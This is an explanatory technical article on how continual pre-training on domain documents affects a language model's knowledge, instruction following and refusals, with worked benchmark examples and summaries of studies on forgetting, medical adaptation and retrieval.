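# Domain Knowledge and Instruction Following in Continually Pre-trained Language Models

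## What continual pre-training and instruction tuning each do to a model

In 2025 the AI company Thinking Machines trained Qwen3-8B, an open chat model, on the company's internal documents. Thinking Machines' *On-Policy Distillation* reports that the model's score on questions about the company rose from 18% to 43%, while its score on IFEval, a test of about 500 prompts whose constraints a program can check, fell from 85% to 45%.

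A language model is a neural network that reads text and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). Continual pre-training trains an existing model further on new documents, still by predicting each next token. People do this because the model lacks facts they need, such as the contents of a medical database or the news since its training data ended. They usually also want the model to answer questions, keep to a requested format and stop when the answer is complete. It learns these behaviors mostly from a different kind of training, done later on different data.

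### The stages that produce an assistant

*Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) is a useful example because it published the data and intermediate models for every stage of a model family. The 7-billion-parameter version was first pre-trained on 5.9 trillion tokens, mostly web pages and academic PDFs. It was then trained on 100 billion tokens with a higher share of mathematics, code and question answering, and on another 50 billion to accustom it to long inputs. The result is a base model, which continues text. For the larger, 32-billion-parameter version, these stages took about 47 days, and turning the base model into an assistant took about nine.

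Developers call the work of those last nine days post-training, and it usually has up to three parts. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the model to reproduce given answers to given prompts. Preference training uses pairs of answers to the same prompt, one better than the other, and shifts probability toward the better one. The usual method is direct preference optimization (DPO). In reinforcement learning, the model generates its own answers, a program or a judging model scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. *WildTrace* (2026) summarises GRPO, a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm in which the model generates several answers to each question and training compares each answer's score with the others in its group.

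*What Broke & Why* (2026) stresses that reinforcement learning can only strengthen what the model already sometimes produces. Thinking Machines concludes from this limit that reinforcement learning shapes behaviour but is a poor way to teach new facts.

Recipes differ a good deal. Teams building models for reasoning or agent work often skip preference training altogether, according to *What Broke & Why*. *Rufus-Air* (Chang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes an Amazon recipe with SFT followed by seven stages of reinforcement learning, one of them devoted to instruction following. That stage raised IFEval from 90.5 to 94.5 and IFBench, a harder test of the same kind, from 63.8 to 77.8. The recipe in the *ZAYA1-8B Technical Report* (2026) used 660 billion tokens for SFT alone, several times what Olmo 3 used in its second stage of base training, and left preference and instruction-following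 rewards to the very end. "Instruction-tuned" therefore covers any base model that has gone through some selection of these stages. Someone who damages such a model often cannot rerun the stages, because the data and reward models are frequently proprietary.

### Two losses

Pre-training and SFT minimise nearly the same quantity. For a document of tokens $x_1, \dots, x_T$, and a model with weights $\theta$, the next-token loss is

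$$L_{\text{doc}}(\theta) = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p_\theta(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1}).$$

Each token adds a penalty that depends on how probable the model thought it was. A token with probability 0.9 adds about 0.1; a token with probability 0.01 adds 4.6. For a prompt $q$ with an answer $y_1, \dots, y_n$, the SFT loss is

$$L_{\text{SFT}}(\theta) = -\sum_{t=1}^{n} \log p_\theta(y_t \mid q, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1}).$$

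The model still processes the prompt, but the prompt's tokens don't count toward the loss. Practitioners call this masking. With masking, only 27.0 billion of the 44.5 billion tokens in Chang and colleagues' SFT data counted toward the loss.

*Instruction Fine-Tuning*, an online chapter of the RLHF Book by the researcher Nathan Lambert, uses the example question "What is the capital of France?" A base model might well continue with "What is the capital of Germany?" If the training document is a list of quiz questions, the document loss counts every word of both questions, and it is higher for a model that predicts an answer after the first question mark. In an SFT example, the loss excludes the question and counts only the answer, "The capital of France is Paris.", and the token that ends it. A model that predicts another question therefore has a higher loss from the first word of the answer.

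A model can learn facts through either continual pre-training or instruction tuning. In continual pre-training, a model that connects Paris with France has a lower loss on geography textbooks and encyclopedias, so training on them teaches that connection. But this training teaches a model whether a question calls for an answer, and how long the answer should be, only to the extent that the documents show it, and most documents are not replies to anyone.

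### Chat templates and end-of-turn tokens

Hugging Face's *Chat templates* explains that a chat model, like a base model, only continues a sequence of tokens. Software therefore has to turn a conversation into one sequence, using a set of rules called the chat template. The template puts a marker before each message, showing whether it comes from the system, the user or the assistant, and usually another marker after it. To get a reply, the software adds the marker that opens the assistant's turn. The model then generates tokens until it produces the end-of-turn token, and the software stops it there.

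These markers are mostly special tokens, single entries in the model's vocabulary that ordinary text does not contain. The model learns to use them during SFT. In an exercise that accompanies the RLHF Book, a small base model at first rambles, repeats the prompt and writes malformed role markers. After a few hundred training steps, it gives short answers and ends them properly. Models learn the chat format quickly but take longer to learn to obey precise constraints. The 7-billion-parameter reasoning version of Olmo 3 scored 77.9 on IFEval after SFT and 88.2 after reinforcement learning.

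Templates also matter when testing an adapted model, because using the wrong one can make the model seem to have lost ability. Two chat models built on the same Mistral base use different markers, and Hugging Face warns that using the wrong markers makes performance drastically worse. If the software omits the marker that opens the assistant's turn, the model may continue the user's message.

When Ettinger and colleagues included chat-formatted data with special tokens in the second stage of base training, the model's score on GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, dropped from 49.43 to 0. When they wrote the same template in ordinary characters, the score was 46.02. The model trained with special tokens had begun to output them, and the scoring program usually could not find its answers, so the zero is weak evidence about its arithmetic ability. The team kept special tokens out of base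 training after that.

### Continual pre-training and its names

Papers use different names for continual pre-training. *Balancing Continuous Pre-Training and Instruction Fine-Tuning* (Jindal, Badrinath and colleagues, 2024) uses "continuous" pre-training, while others use "continued", "extended" or "domain-adaptive" pre-training. "Mid-training" is a newer term. *OctoThinker* (2025) notes that the field has not agreed on a definition, and defines it as a stage that needs more data and computation than post-training but less than pre-training, and that markedly changes the quality and mix of the data.

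In *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions*, Liu, Neubig and Xiong (2025) distinguish mid-training, which keeps some general text in the mix, from continued pre-training, which switches entirely to specialised text. They add that continued pre-training is mid-training with the share of general text set to zero, and that in practice both are more next-token training. Since the two differ only in proportion, "continual pre-training" can refer to both as long as one states the share of general text.

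Continual pre-training is older than chat models. In *Don't Stop Pretraining*, Gururangan, Marasović and colleagues (2020) started with RoBERTa, a model trained to fill in masked words in more than 160 gigabytes of text. They trained it further on one of four domains (biomedical papers, computer science papers, news, product reviews) in a single pass over 2 to 8 billion tokens, then trained a classifier on top for each of eight tasks. The gains were largest in the domains least like RoBERTa's original data. The score for classifying the purpose of citations in computer science papers rose from 63.0 to 75.4, while the score for sorting news by topic stayed at 93.9.

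They also adapted the model to an irrelevant domain, as a control, to test whether training on more text of any kind would help. It mostly did not. For example, on identifying relations between chemicals and proteins, the unadapted model scored 81.9, the model adapted to biomedical papers scored 84.2, and the model adapted to product reviews scored 79.4.

However, RoBERTa had no instruction following to lose. Gururangan and colleagues trained a separate classifier for each task after training on the domain text, so the domain training could not damage behavior that users already depended on. They speculated, but did not test, that training on a task's own text before the broader domain text would make the model forget the task text. Continual pre-training of a finished chat model follows the same risky order, since the domain text comes after instruction tuning.

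### What counts as instruction following

Instruction following means doing what the prompt asks within its stated constraints, such as format, length and required content. If a pharmacist asks for a drug's interactions in under sixty words, a fifty-word reply that gets an interaction wrong fails on knowledge, while a correct reply of four hundred words fails on instruction following. Working out a safe dose from the patient's weight and kidney function would require reasoning. Refusal is different because the model should not do what the prompt asks, as when someone wants help poisoning a relative.

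These abilities overlap in use, but training can move them separately. The scores of the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3.1 Instruct after each stage of post-training show how far apart they can travel:

| Test | Ability | After SFT | After preference training | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | Instruction following | 87.7 | 87.3 | 88.8 |
| PopQA | Recall of facts | 23.7 | 28.5 | 25.0 |
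| MATH | Mathematical reasoning | 74.4 | 86.6 | 93.4 |
| Safety suite | Safe behaviour, including refusal | 92.1 | 88.9 | 89.5 |

The mathematics score rose 19 points, while the IFEval score barely changed. Ettinger and colleagues put the typical spread between repeated runs at 0.88 points for IFEval and 0.16 for PopQA. The changes in IFEval here may therefore be mostly noise, but the rise and fall in PopQA are probably real.

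*How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2025) provides some evidence from inside the network as well. The researchers used causal tracing to compare base models with their post-trained versions. They gave a model a true statement, such as that Paris is in France, and then a false one, such as that Seattle is in France. They copied the network's internal activity from the true run into the false run, one layer and one token at a time, and recorded where this shifted the model's output toward "true". The fact seems to be stored in those places. For Llama-3.1-8B, the resulting maps for the base and instruction-tuned models correlated at 0.98 or above on all seven sets of statements.

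Refusal behaved differently. Researchers can represent it as a direction in the network's activity that separates harmful prompts from harmless ones, and Du and colleagues found that post-training changed this direction. The base model's refusal direction had only a limited effect when they transferred it to the tuned model.

The evidence is too limited to show that models store facts separately from behaviour, a separation that would make adaptation easy. The study used very simple statements and did not trace how models follow instructions about format or length. Copying activity from the tuned model into the base model also often failed, which suggests that post-training adds new ways of representing facts even when it does not change where they are stored.

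### Weights as a vector, and forgetting

An 8-billion-parameter model is a list of 8 billion numbers, and one can treat the list as a single vector $\theta$, a point in a space with 8 billion dimensions. Training moves the point. In the simplest form each step is

$$\theta_{k+1} = \theta_k - \eta \nabla J(\theta_k),$$

where $J$ is the loss, $\nabla J$ is the direction in which it rises fastest, and $\eta$ sets the length of the step. Instruction tuning moves the base model's point to a new place, and document training moves it again, with no set of coordinates reserved for facts or for manners. Because the points are vectors, one can also subtract them: Jindal and colleagues call the instruction-tuned weights minus the base weights the instruction residual.

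Catastrophic forgetting is the loss of an earlier ability through training on something else. (The adjective is conventional; the loss can be partial.) Liu and colleagues measure it as the rise in the old loss, $J_{\text{old}}$, over the course of training on a new one, $J_{\text{new}}$. For one small step the change in the old loss is roughly

$$-\eta \, \langle \nabla J_{\text{old}}, \nabla J_{\text{new}} \rangle,$$

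plus a remainder whose bound grows with the square of the step length. The angle brackets denote the inner product, which is positive when the two gradients point in broadly the same direction and negative when they conflict.

For example, suppose a toy model has two weights, the gradient of the new loss is (1, 0), the gradient of the old loss is (−0.5, 1), and the step length is 0.1. One step on the new loss lowers it by about 0.1 and raises the old loss by about 0.05. The update uses only the new gradient, so it does not account for the increase in the old loss.

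Papers measure forgetting in different ways. Liu and colleagues use loss on general web text, while Jindal and colleagues use the drop in scores on tests of instruction-tuned behaviour. A model could do well on the first measure and badly on the second, since it may predict web text as well as before but respond to a question about France with a question about Germany instead of answering it.

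## How to measure domain knowledge and instruction following

A score of 60% on medical questions means little without the original model's score, so anyone who adapts a model should test it both before and after training. Both tests need the same questions, chat template, generation settings and scoring program. When training starts from a base model, the fairer comparison for behaviour is the instruction-tuned model that the developer released with it, because users would otherwise use that model.

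### Testing for knowledge

The most direct test is to ask closed-book questions about the new documents, which the model must answer without seeing them, as in Thinking Machines' questions about the company. The questions should be worded differently from the documents, since a model may complete a familiar sentence and still fail a question about it. Asking each question again with the relevant passage in the prompt helps explain wrong answers. If the model now answers correctly, it lacked the fact. If it still fails, the problem is something else, perhaps its reasoning or the form of its answer.

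*AusClinBench* (2026), a test of models against current Australian clinical policy, makes a similar distinction between failures of recall and failures of reasoning. It runs each item under two conditions and counts a reasoning failure only when the model misses the item under both. In a recent version, 20.1% of answers were recall failures and 2.4% were reasoning failures.

Public benchmarks cover more of a field and allow comparison with other models. *TCMQA* (Huang, Lin and Lin, 2026) collected 38,279 five-option questions from Chinese licensing exams in traditional Chinese medicine and tested 29 instruction-tuned models on them. Scores ranged from 19%, about chance level, to 78%. As a human baseline, the majority vote of three licensed practitioners was correct on 64.9% of a 4,801-question subset.

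Across model families, size did not predict scores well. Google's Gemma 3 with 12 billion parameters scored 39.6%, while Alibaba's Qwen2 with 1.5 billion scored 60.8%. Huang and colleagues think this is most likely because Qwen's pre-training data held far more Chinese text, though they did not test that explanation. Running the benchmark before training can therefore show that a different starting model already has much of the knowledge in the documents. But a public benchmark may fail to measure the adaptation at all, because a licensing exam won't cover a hospital's own protocols.

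### IFEval's four scores

*Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models* (Zhou, Lu and colleagues, 2023) introduces IFEval, a test with 541 prompts. Each prompt contains at least one of 25 types of instruction, such as a word count, required keywords, a set number of bullet points, output in JSON (a structured data format) or a ban on commas.

The strict score checks the response exactly as the model wrote it. The loose score checks eight versions of the response, made by applying every combination of three edits (removing markdown asterisks, dropping the first line, dropping the last line), including no edit. An instruction passes if any version satisfies it, so an otherwise correct response can still pass if it opens with a line such as "Sure, here it is:". Both scores can be calculated per prompt, where every instruction in the prompt must pass, or per instruction, which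 gives four scores in total.

Suppose a model receives two prompts. The first asks for side effects of ibuprofen in exactly three bullet points, without commas, ending with the phrase "Ask your pharmacist." The model writes three bullets without commas and bolds the closing phrase, which surrounds it with asterisks. The second asks for an explanation of insurance deductibles in at least 60 words, all in lowercase, including the word "premium". The model writes 45 lowercase words, including "premium".

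| Prompt | Constraint | Strict | Loose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ibuprofen | Three bullet points | Pass | Pass |
| Ibuprofen | No commas | Pass | Pass |
| Ibuprofen | Closing phrase | Fail | Pass |
| Deductibles | At least 60 words | Fail | Fail |
| Deductibles | All lowercase | Pass | Pass |
| Deductibles | Includes "premium" | Pass | Pass |

Under strict checking, four of the six instructions pass, but neither prompt passes in full, so the instruction-level score is 67% and the prompt-level score is 0%. Under loose checking, the ibuprofen prompt passes, and the scores rise to 83% for instructions and 50% for prompts. None of these scores depends on whether ibuprofen causes the listed side effects.

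The gaps between these scores are smaller in practice. In 2023, OpenAI's GPT-4 scored 76.9% on the harshest measure (prompt-level, strict) and 85.4% on the most lenient (instruction-level, loose). Google's weaker PaLM 2 S scored 43.1% and 59.1%. The choice of score could easily account for a five-point difference between two papers, but not for a 40-point fall like the one at Thinking Machines.

The loose score can also be wrong. Zhou and colleagues warn that a response over its word limit can pass once the program drops the first line, and they treat the loose score as a supplement to the strict one. Both scores are also subject to sampling error. If we treat the 541 prompts as a random sample of possible requests, a prompt-level score near 85% has a standard error of about 1.5 points, so a fall of two or three points could be chance.

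### When a format failure looks like lost knowledge

A knowledge score can fall because the model has stopped answering in the expected form. Suppose a multiple-choice question asks which organ produces insulin, and the prompt requires a letter as the answer. The correct option, the pancreas, is B. After training on medical articles, the model instead writes "The discovery of insulin transformed the treatment of diabetes." Exact-match scoring marks this response wrong because it isn't "B".

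The alternative is to generate nothing and let the program pick the option to which the model gives the highest probability. For a question $q$ with options $a_1, \dots, a_m$, the model's choice is

$$\hat{a} = \arg\max_{a_i} f\big(\log p_\theta(a_i \mid q)\big),$$

where $f$ is an optional adjustment, usually division by the answer's length, so that long options don't lose merely for being long. If the model gives the letter B a probability of 0.04 and every other letter less than 0.01, it gets the insulin question right, although it would hardly ever have written B.

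*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (the RLHF Book, 2025) explains that exact match is standard after post-training, but likelihood scoring is more common for pre-training because base models lack the question-and-answer format that exact match needs. Published scores for a base model and a chat model on the same benchmark may therefore come from different methods.

Huang and colleagues measure both domain knowledge and instruction following from a single short generation. They look for option letters in the generated text and record which letter had the highest probability at the first token. A model that has learned the answer but can't produce the required format fails the text check but passes the probability check. Jindal and colleagues' strict and flexible scores for the same maths answers serve a similar purpose.

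Exact match can also mark a correct answer as wrong. *AusClinBench* inspected the items that models seemed unable to reason through and found correct answers worded differently from the key, such as "the entire limb" instead of "entire_limb". After it added answer options to nine of these items, apparent reasoning failures fell from 168 to 77. Some of that drop may have occurred because options make a question easier, although the incorrect options were either answers that models had given or real alternatives in the same rule.

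Taking the most likely option as the model's answer can make the score depend on wording. *Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?* (2026) points out that two wordings of the same answer can have different probabilities, because the probability is calculated from the exact tokens. Training on documents that favour one wording could therefore raise a score without teaching the model any new facts. Single-letter options avoid much of this problem.

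*Cultural Awareness is Represented but Not Decoded* (2026) tested 18 open models on mythology and found an accuracy of 0.67 when they chose the most likely of ten options and 0.26 when they generated answers freely. The researchers attribute only part of this gap to format and think that the models fail to produce much of what they know when generating.

The size of the gap between the two accuracies is hard to interpret on its own. Whether the gap widens with training is more informative. If accuracy on generated answers falls from 60% to 40% while accuracy on the option to which the model assigns the highest probability stays at 70%, the model has probably kept the facts but become worse at stating them on request. If both fall by 20 points, lost knowledge is a more plausible explanation.

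### Counting forgotten items

Averages can hide forgetting even when the scoring is sound. A model that learns one fact for each fact it loses keeps the same score, even if a user needs one of the lost facts. Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2025) therefore compare answers item by item in *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*. They call a change from right to wrong "forgetting" and a change from wrong to right "backward transfer".

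On multiple-choice tests some of these changes are luck. Harmon and colleagues assume that a model either knows an answer or guesses evenly among the $k$ options. For every $k-1$ wrong guesses there should then be one lucky one, so if accuracy is $a$, the share of lucky answers is $(1-a)/(k-1)$. They multiply the lucky share before training by the error rate after it, and subtract the result from raw forgetting $F$:

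$$F_{\text{true}} = \max\left(F - \frac{1-a_{\text{pre}}}{k-1}\,(1-a_{\text{post}}),\; 0\right).$$

A model can score 70% on a four-option test both before and after training even though 12% of items go from right to wrong and another 12% from wrong to right. The estimated share of items guessed correctly is 0.30/3 = 0.10, and the correction for guessing is 0.10 × 0.30 = 0.03. Subtracting this from the 12% that went from right to wrong gives a corrected forgetting of 9%.

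The correction may well be too small, because it assumes that a lucky guess has the same 30% chance of becoming wrong as any other answer. If the model still lacks the knowledge and guesses again at random, it will be wrong 75% of the time, which would make the correction 7.5 points and forgetting only 4.5%. If it tends to repeat its old guesses, fewer lucky guesses will become wrong answers, so the true figures may lie between the two estimates.

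The study covered several kinds of further training. For continual pre-training on a domain, it compared Alibaba's Qwen2.5 base models with the coding and mathematics models Alibaba built from them, using general benchmarks in subjects such as science, logic and culture. The figures below are percentages of items after the correction for guessing, except the share forgotten, which is forgetting divided by the model's corrected accuracy before the further training.

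| Domain-trained model | Known before | Forgotten | Share forgotten | Gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coder, 3B | 50.9 | 6.8 | 13% | 5.1 |
| Coder, 7B | 60.4 | 7.6 | 13% | 6.2 |
| Coder, 14B | 71.8 | 8.0 | 11% | 4.2 |
| Coder, 32B | 74.6 | 6.4 | 9% | 5.1 |
| Math, 7B | 60.4 | 12.9 | 21% | 6.3 |

Harmon and colleagues describe this as low to moderate forgetting that declines a little with size. The decline is clear in the share forgotten but hard to see in the raw figures. The mathematics model did much worse than the coding models and lost 20 points in the liberal arts, which include history, law and philosophy.

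These losses look small compared with the drop in IFEval scores at Thinking Machines, but the two results are hard to compare. Harmon and colleagues started from base models, which had no finished instruction tuning to damage. They also included worked examples in the prompt to teach the answer format, while an IFEval prompt contains only the request.

The same domain-trained models appeared to forget a great deal when they were tested with a chat template and no examples in the prompt. For instance, a coding model asked who was president of the United States might respond and then continue into code that contained possible answers. Restoring the examples removed much of the apparent loss. A model can therefore keep most of its facts and still do badly on IFEval because it no longer follows plain requests.

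### CapTrack and the abilities IFEval leaves out

IFEval checks one reply to one message, so it can't detect when a model stops following a rule the user set two messages earlier, calls a search tool with the wrong arguments, or helps with requests it used to refuse. *CapTrack* (Thede, Winzeck and colleagues, 2026) assembles a broader set of tests from 28 existing benchmarks. Several of the researchers work at Thomson Reuters, a legal-information company that trains its own domain models, called Thomson.

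They sort abilities into three groups. "CAN" covers what a model can do with an ideal prompt, such as recalling facts, reasoning, and handling rephrased questions or other languages. "WILL" covers what it does by default: whether it answers or refuses, how much it includes, and how long its answers are. "HOW" covers execution, which includes IFEval, valid output formats, tool calls, multi-turn conversations, long inputs, and citations.

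The researchers trained seven instruction-tuned models with 4 to 80 billion parameters, using SFT on 60,000 examples (half legal or medical, half general), DPO on 126,000 preference examples, or both in sequence. They report each change as a percentage of the original score, which makes models that start high look steadier: an 8-point loss counts as −10% from a score of 80 but −20% from a score of 40. Fourteen of the 52 metrics use another language model as a judge, but changing the judge moved the results by only about one percentage point.

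SFT on the legal mixture produced these average changes in the three model families:

| Ability | Llama | Gemma | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction following | −13.5% | −2.9% | −2.1% |
| Coverage of the expected content | −14.1% | −18.5% | −0.9% |
| Length of answers | −35.8% | −39.3% | −3.4% |
| Use of bullets, tables and emojis | −41.3% | −46.5% | −6.9% |

The ability to keep commitments across turns also fell, by 16.6% for Llama and 10.2% for Gemma. Tool use was steadier, and its largest loss from SFT was 7.2%, for Llama. Multilingual ability was the weak point of the first group and fell by as much as 29.4%. After legal training, one 80-billion-parameter Qwen model made small gains on both a general knowledge test and IFEval, so it would have passed a conventional check, but its multilingual score fell by 16.4%.

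DPO was much gentler. With the data size, domain mix and training settings matched, average forgetting was 2.7% for DPO and 12.7% for SFT.

Not all of these changes are damage. Thede and colleagues acknowledge that shorter answers may suit a law firm. One of the largest falls, 54.9% for Gemma, came on prompts from which the researchers had removed the question. The score is how often a model attempts an answer anyway, though declining is arguably the better response.

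To test whether specialised data caused the forgetting, Thede and colleagues also replaced the legal mixtures with samples of the same size from Tulu 3, a general post-training dataset. Forgetting was no lower overall. Models trained on the general data did slightly worse on instruction following and better on output format. The legal SFT mixture was already half general data, which weakened the comparison, but removing that half gave equally mixed results. Further training itself therefore seems to matter more than the subject of the data, at least when the data consists of example answers and preferences. The researchers did not train on plain documents, so their figures can't be used as measurements of forgetting in continual pre-training.

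### Refusals after domain training

Refusal needs its own test because it can fall sharply while other scores barely change. In *SafeAnchor*, Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on medical, then legal, then coding examples, 5,000 in each field. Its average score on tests in those fields rose from 38.2 to 62.7, and its score on MMLU, a broad knowledge test, fell only from 46.1 to 44.8. Its safety score fell from 91.4 to 43.6, and Mistral-7B-Instruct's fell about as far, from 88.7 to 39.2. The safety score averages refusals of harmful prompts with measures of truthfulness and social bias, so it isn't a refusal rate.

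Fine-tuning can make a model less safe even when the training data contain nothing harmful. *Unforgotten Safety* (2025) reports that Llama 2 and Mistral models complied with more harmful requests after fine-tuning on school arithmetic, sentiment classification or code. Mixing in safety examples helps only partly. When Guo and colleagues made them 10% of each Llama training set, the final safety score was 64.8.

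Both studies used SFT, and the evidence on document training is more indirect. Harmon and colleagues summarise a 2024 study in which Li and Lee continued pre-training models that already had safety and preference training, and found notable losses in the behaviour that the earlier training had taught. Until someone measures refusals directly after document training, anyone adapting a model this way should assume that refusals can weaken, and test for it. The tests should include both harmful requests and harmless ones that resemble them, such as a pharmacist's question about overdoses, because refusing a harmless request is also a failure.

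## When training on domain text adds knowledge

Training on documents is worth the risk to instruction following and refusals only if it teaches the model something new. That depends largely on the model's earlier training data. A hospital's internal protocols are new to almost any public model, but many models have already trained on papers from PubMed, the public database of biomedical research.

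### Recent events

Text written after a model's training data ended is a convenient source of new facts. Öncel, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Time-Incremental Continued Pretraining of LLMs*, trained six open models on educational web pages collected after each model's cutoff date. They then asked questions drawn from daily news, some about events before the cutoff and some about events after it. Accuracy changed by these numbers of percentage points:

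| Model | True/false, before cutoff | True/false, after cutoff | Multiple choice, before cutoff | Multiple choice, after cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 7B | +16.7 | +12.2 | +2.0 | +5.8 |
| Gemma 3 1B | +7.7 | +5.1 | −1.0 | +4.7 |
| OLMo 2 1B | +7.7 | +4.8 | +3.4 | +3.2 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | +3.0 | +4.9 | −2.6 | +6.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −0.3 | +1.9 | +1.1 | +3.1 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | −2.5 | −1.1 | +0.2 | +1.2 |

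On multiple-choice questions, the models gained an average of about 4 points on new events and only 0.5 on old ones, which suggests that they learned new facts. On true/false questions, they gained slightly more on old events than on new ones, so something besides new facts must have helped. Öncel and colleagues point out that 60 to 70% of the web addresses in the new crawls had appeared in earlier crawls, so the training also repeated older material. The models may also have become better at true/false questions in general.

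Five of the six models even improved on questions from pages published later than anything in the new training text. The researchers treat this as evidence that the models had not just memorised pages. It also suggests that part of the gain did not come from learning the particular facts in the questions.

They think models gain less when their original training used more tokens per parameter, which would explain the weak results for most of the Llama models. Six models are too few to settle this, and Llama 3.2 3B had the largest multiple-choice gain on new events.

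### Medical text the model may already know

Developers of medical models often reported large gains from training on biomedical papers. In *Medical Adaptation of Large Language and Vision-Language Models*, Jeong, Garg and colleagues (2024) compared seven such models with the models they were trained from. For each model separately, they used the best of up to 110 combinations of prompt format and worked examples. They counted a win only when the 95% confidence interval for the difference in accuracy excluded zero.

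Without worked examples in the prompt, the medical models won 9.4% of the comparisons. The win rate rose to 70.5% when the researchers instead chose the prompt to suit the medical model, used the same prompt for the model it was compared with, and ignored statistical uncertainty. A developer who tunes a prompt on the new model and then tests the old model with the same prompt can therefore measure a gain that is mostly not real.

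With three worked examples and separately chosen prompts, the medical models won 12.1% of comparisons, tied 49.8% and lost 38.2%. Many of the losses came from answer format. When the researchers allowed only option letters as output, losses fell to 14.7%. Wins also fell slightly, to 11.2%, so format problems can't explain why the models gained so little.

Jeong and colleagues suggest that the starting models already had much of the knowledge. Almost all the medical models had trained mainly on PubMed, which is often included in open datasets commonly used for general pre-training. They could not check this directly because the makers of the general models had not published their training data.

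A longer version of the study, *The Limited Impact of Medical Adaptation of Large Language and Vision-Language Models* (Jeong, Mani and colleagues, 2024), added three models, as well as tasks based on real clinical notes. It also fine-tuned both models in each pair on the test's training questions. After this fine-tuning, the medical models led by an average of 1.6% on medical knowledge and had no significant advantage on clinical notes.

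When the prompt contained no examples, two medical models built on Llama 2 70B outperformed it on clinical-note tasks, one on 75% of them and the other on 87.5%. Their developers had started from a base model and included conversations or question-and-answer data in the training, so the gains may reflect better instruction following more than medical knowledge.

### German medical models in 2026

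The models in those comparisons date from 2023 and 2024, and most of the medical text was in English. In *Can Continual Pre-training Bridge the Performance Gap*, Doll, Schulze Buschhoff and colleagues (2026) worked in German, for which medical training data is scarcer. They asked whether an adapted model with 7 billion parameters could compete with a general one with 24 billion. This matters to hospitals because data protection rules push them towards models small enough to run on their own machines.

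The researchers used an existing chat model to label about 260,000 German web pages as medical or not, then trained a small classifier on those labels. The classifier reduced 428 million pages to 7.3 million, which contain 5.1 billion words. The researchers then trained three instruction-tuned models on this text for two passes, or 19 to 25 billion tokens per model.

They then merged each trained model with the original chat model to recover instruction following. They used spherical linear interpolation (SLERP), which moves between two sets of weights along an arc instead of a straight line. These are the average scores on four German medical tests:

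| Starting model | Original | After training | After merging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 49.7 | 56.3 | 56.5 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 59.1 | 64.9 | 65.3 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 71.9 | 73.5 | 74.9 |

The merged Qwen model closed about half the gap to the original 24-billion-parameter model. Each average has a standard error of about 1.5 to 1.7 points, so the smaller models' gains are fairly convincing, but the larger model's gain from training alone is not.

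Doll and colleagues also trained Qwen on the same amount of random German web text, of which less than 1% was medical. This raised its score from 59.1 to 61.7, while training on the medical text raised it to 64.9. Nearly half the gain from the medical text may therefore have come from more practice in German. A team adapting a model in a language it handles poorly should run the same control before attributing the gain to its domain documents.

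GPT-4.1-mini compared the models' open-ended answers to medical questions and judged which were better. The merged Qwen model beat the original Qwen model 66% of the time. Merging raised Qwen's win rate against the 24-billion-parameter model from 9% to 31%, but it still lost most comparisons. The merged version of the larger model did worse than its original, even though its test scores were higher.

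The evidence on instruction following is weaker. The researchers say merging restored this ability, but they left the unmerged models out of the judged comparison and ran no test like IFEval. Even after merging, Mistral 7B mixed languages in 207 of 216 answers, compared with 12 for the original model.

### Adding domain text during pre-training

An organisation that pre-trains its own model can include its domain text from the start. In experiments published in March 2026, researchers pre-trained models with 1 billion parameters on 200 billion tokens, of which up to 5% came from a domain collection of 300 million tokens. At 5%, pre-training covers the collection about 33 times (0.05 × 200 billion ÷ 300 million). The researchers then fine-tuned these models on the domain text alone and compared them with a model trained on this text only during fine-tuning.

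Early exposure lowered the final loss on unseen domain text by 2.0% for symbolic music, 1.5% for mathematical proofs and 0.8% for chemistry. For proofs, this was enough for a 1-billion-parameter model to beat a 3-billion-parameter model without early exposure. For chemistry, which is closer to ordinary web text, it closed only 23% of the gap between the two model sizes. Models with early exposure also lost less of their ability to predict general text during fine-tuning.

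The researchers think that the surrounding general text keeps the model from memorising the domain collection, even after many passes. Mixing 10% or 20% general text into the later fine-tuning slowed overfitting but did not make up for the lack of early exposure to domain text. With a very small collection of 3 million tokens, however, the repetition led to overfitting in long pre-training runs, and early exposure could make the final model worse.

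Few organisations can act on this result because pre-training a model costs far more than adapting an open one. The researchers estimated that training the smaller model from scratch would pay for itself only after the model had processed about 1 trillion tokens in use. For other organisations, the result is a reason to look for a starting model already pre-trained on text from the field.

### Comparison with retrieval

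Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) supplies information without changing the model's weights. Software searches a collection for passages related to the question and places them in the prompt. If a hospital changes a dosing protocol, it can replace the document, and the next answer can draw on the new version and cite it. *To Memorize or to Retrieve* (2026) notes that facts stored in weights are hard to update and hard to trace to a source.

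The search can miss a passage the model needs, which is more likely when a question depends on several facts, such as a patient's kidney function, the drug's usual dose and the hospital's own limit. Even when the model receives all the passages, it can fail to combine them. If the model decides when to search, it may not search at all, and *From Memorization to Absorption* (2026) warns that partial knowledge can be enough for it to give a confident wrong answer.

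Light training on raw text usually improves answers less than retrieval does. *Fine-Tuning vs. RAG for Multi-Hop Question Answering with Novel Knowledge* (Yang, Song and colleagues, 2026) tested three older models with 7 billion parameters on new four-option questions that required combining facts about events in 2024. The models initially scored 28 to 33%, little better than chance. Training on articles about the events raised their scores to 32 to 39%, while retrieval raised them to 65 to 75%. However, the researchers trained only small additions to two parts of each attention layer, so the result is weak evidence about full training on a large collection.

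Supervised training on questions gave the highest scores, 81 to 88%. But the training questions came from the same event descriptions as the test questions, so the training covered much of the material in the test.

*Synthetic continued pretraining* (Yang, Band and colleagues, 2024) tested Llama 3 8B on questions about 265 articles and short books, which had 1.3 million tokens in total. The model answered 39.5% of the questions correctly before further training, and training on the raw text lowered that score. GPT-4 then wrote 455 million tokens about how the people, places and ideas in each text were related, and training on this synthetic text raised accuracy to 56.2%. With retrieval, the original model reached 60.4% and the model trained on synthetic text reached 62.6%.

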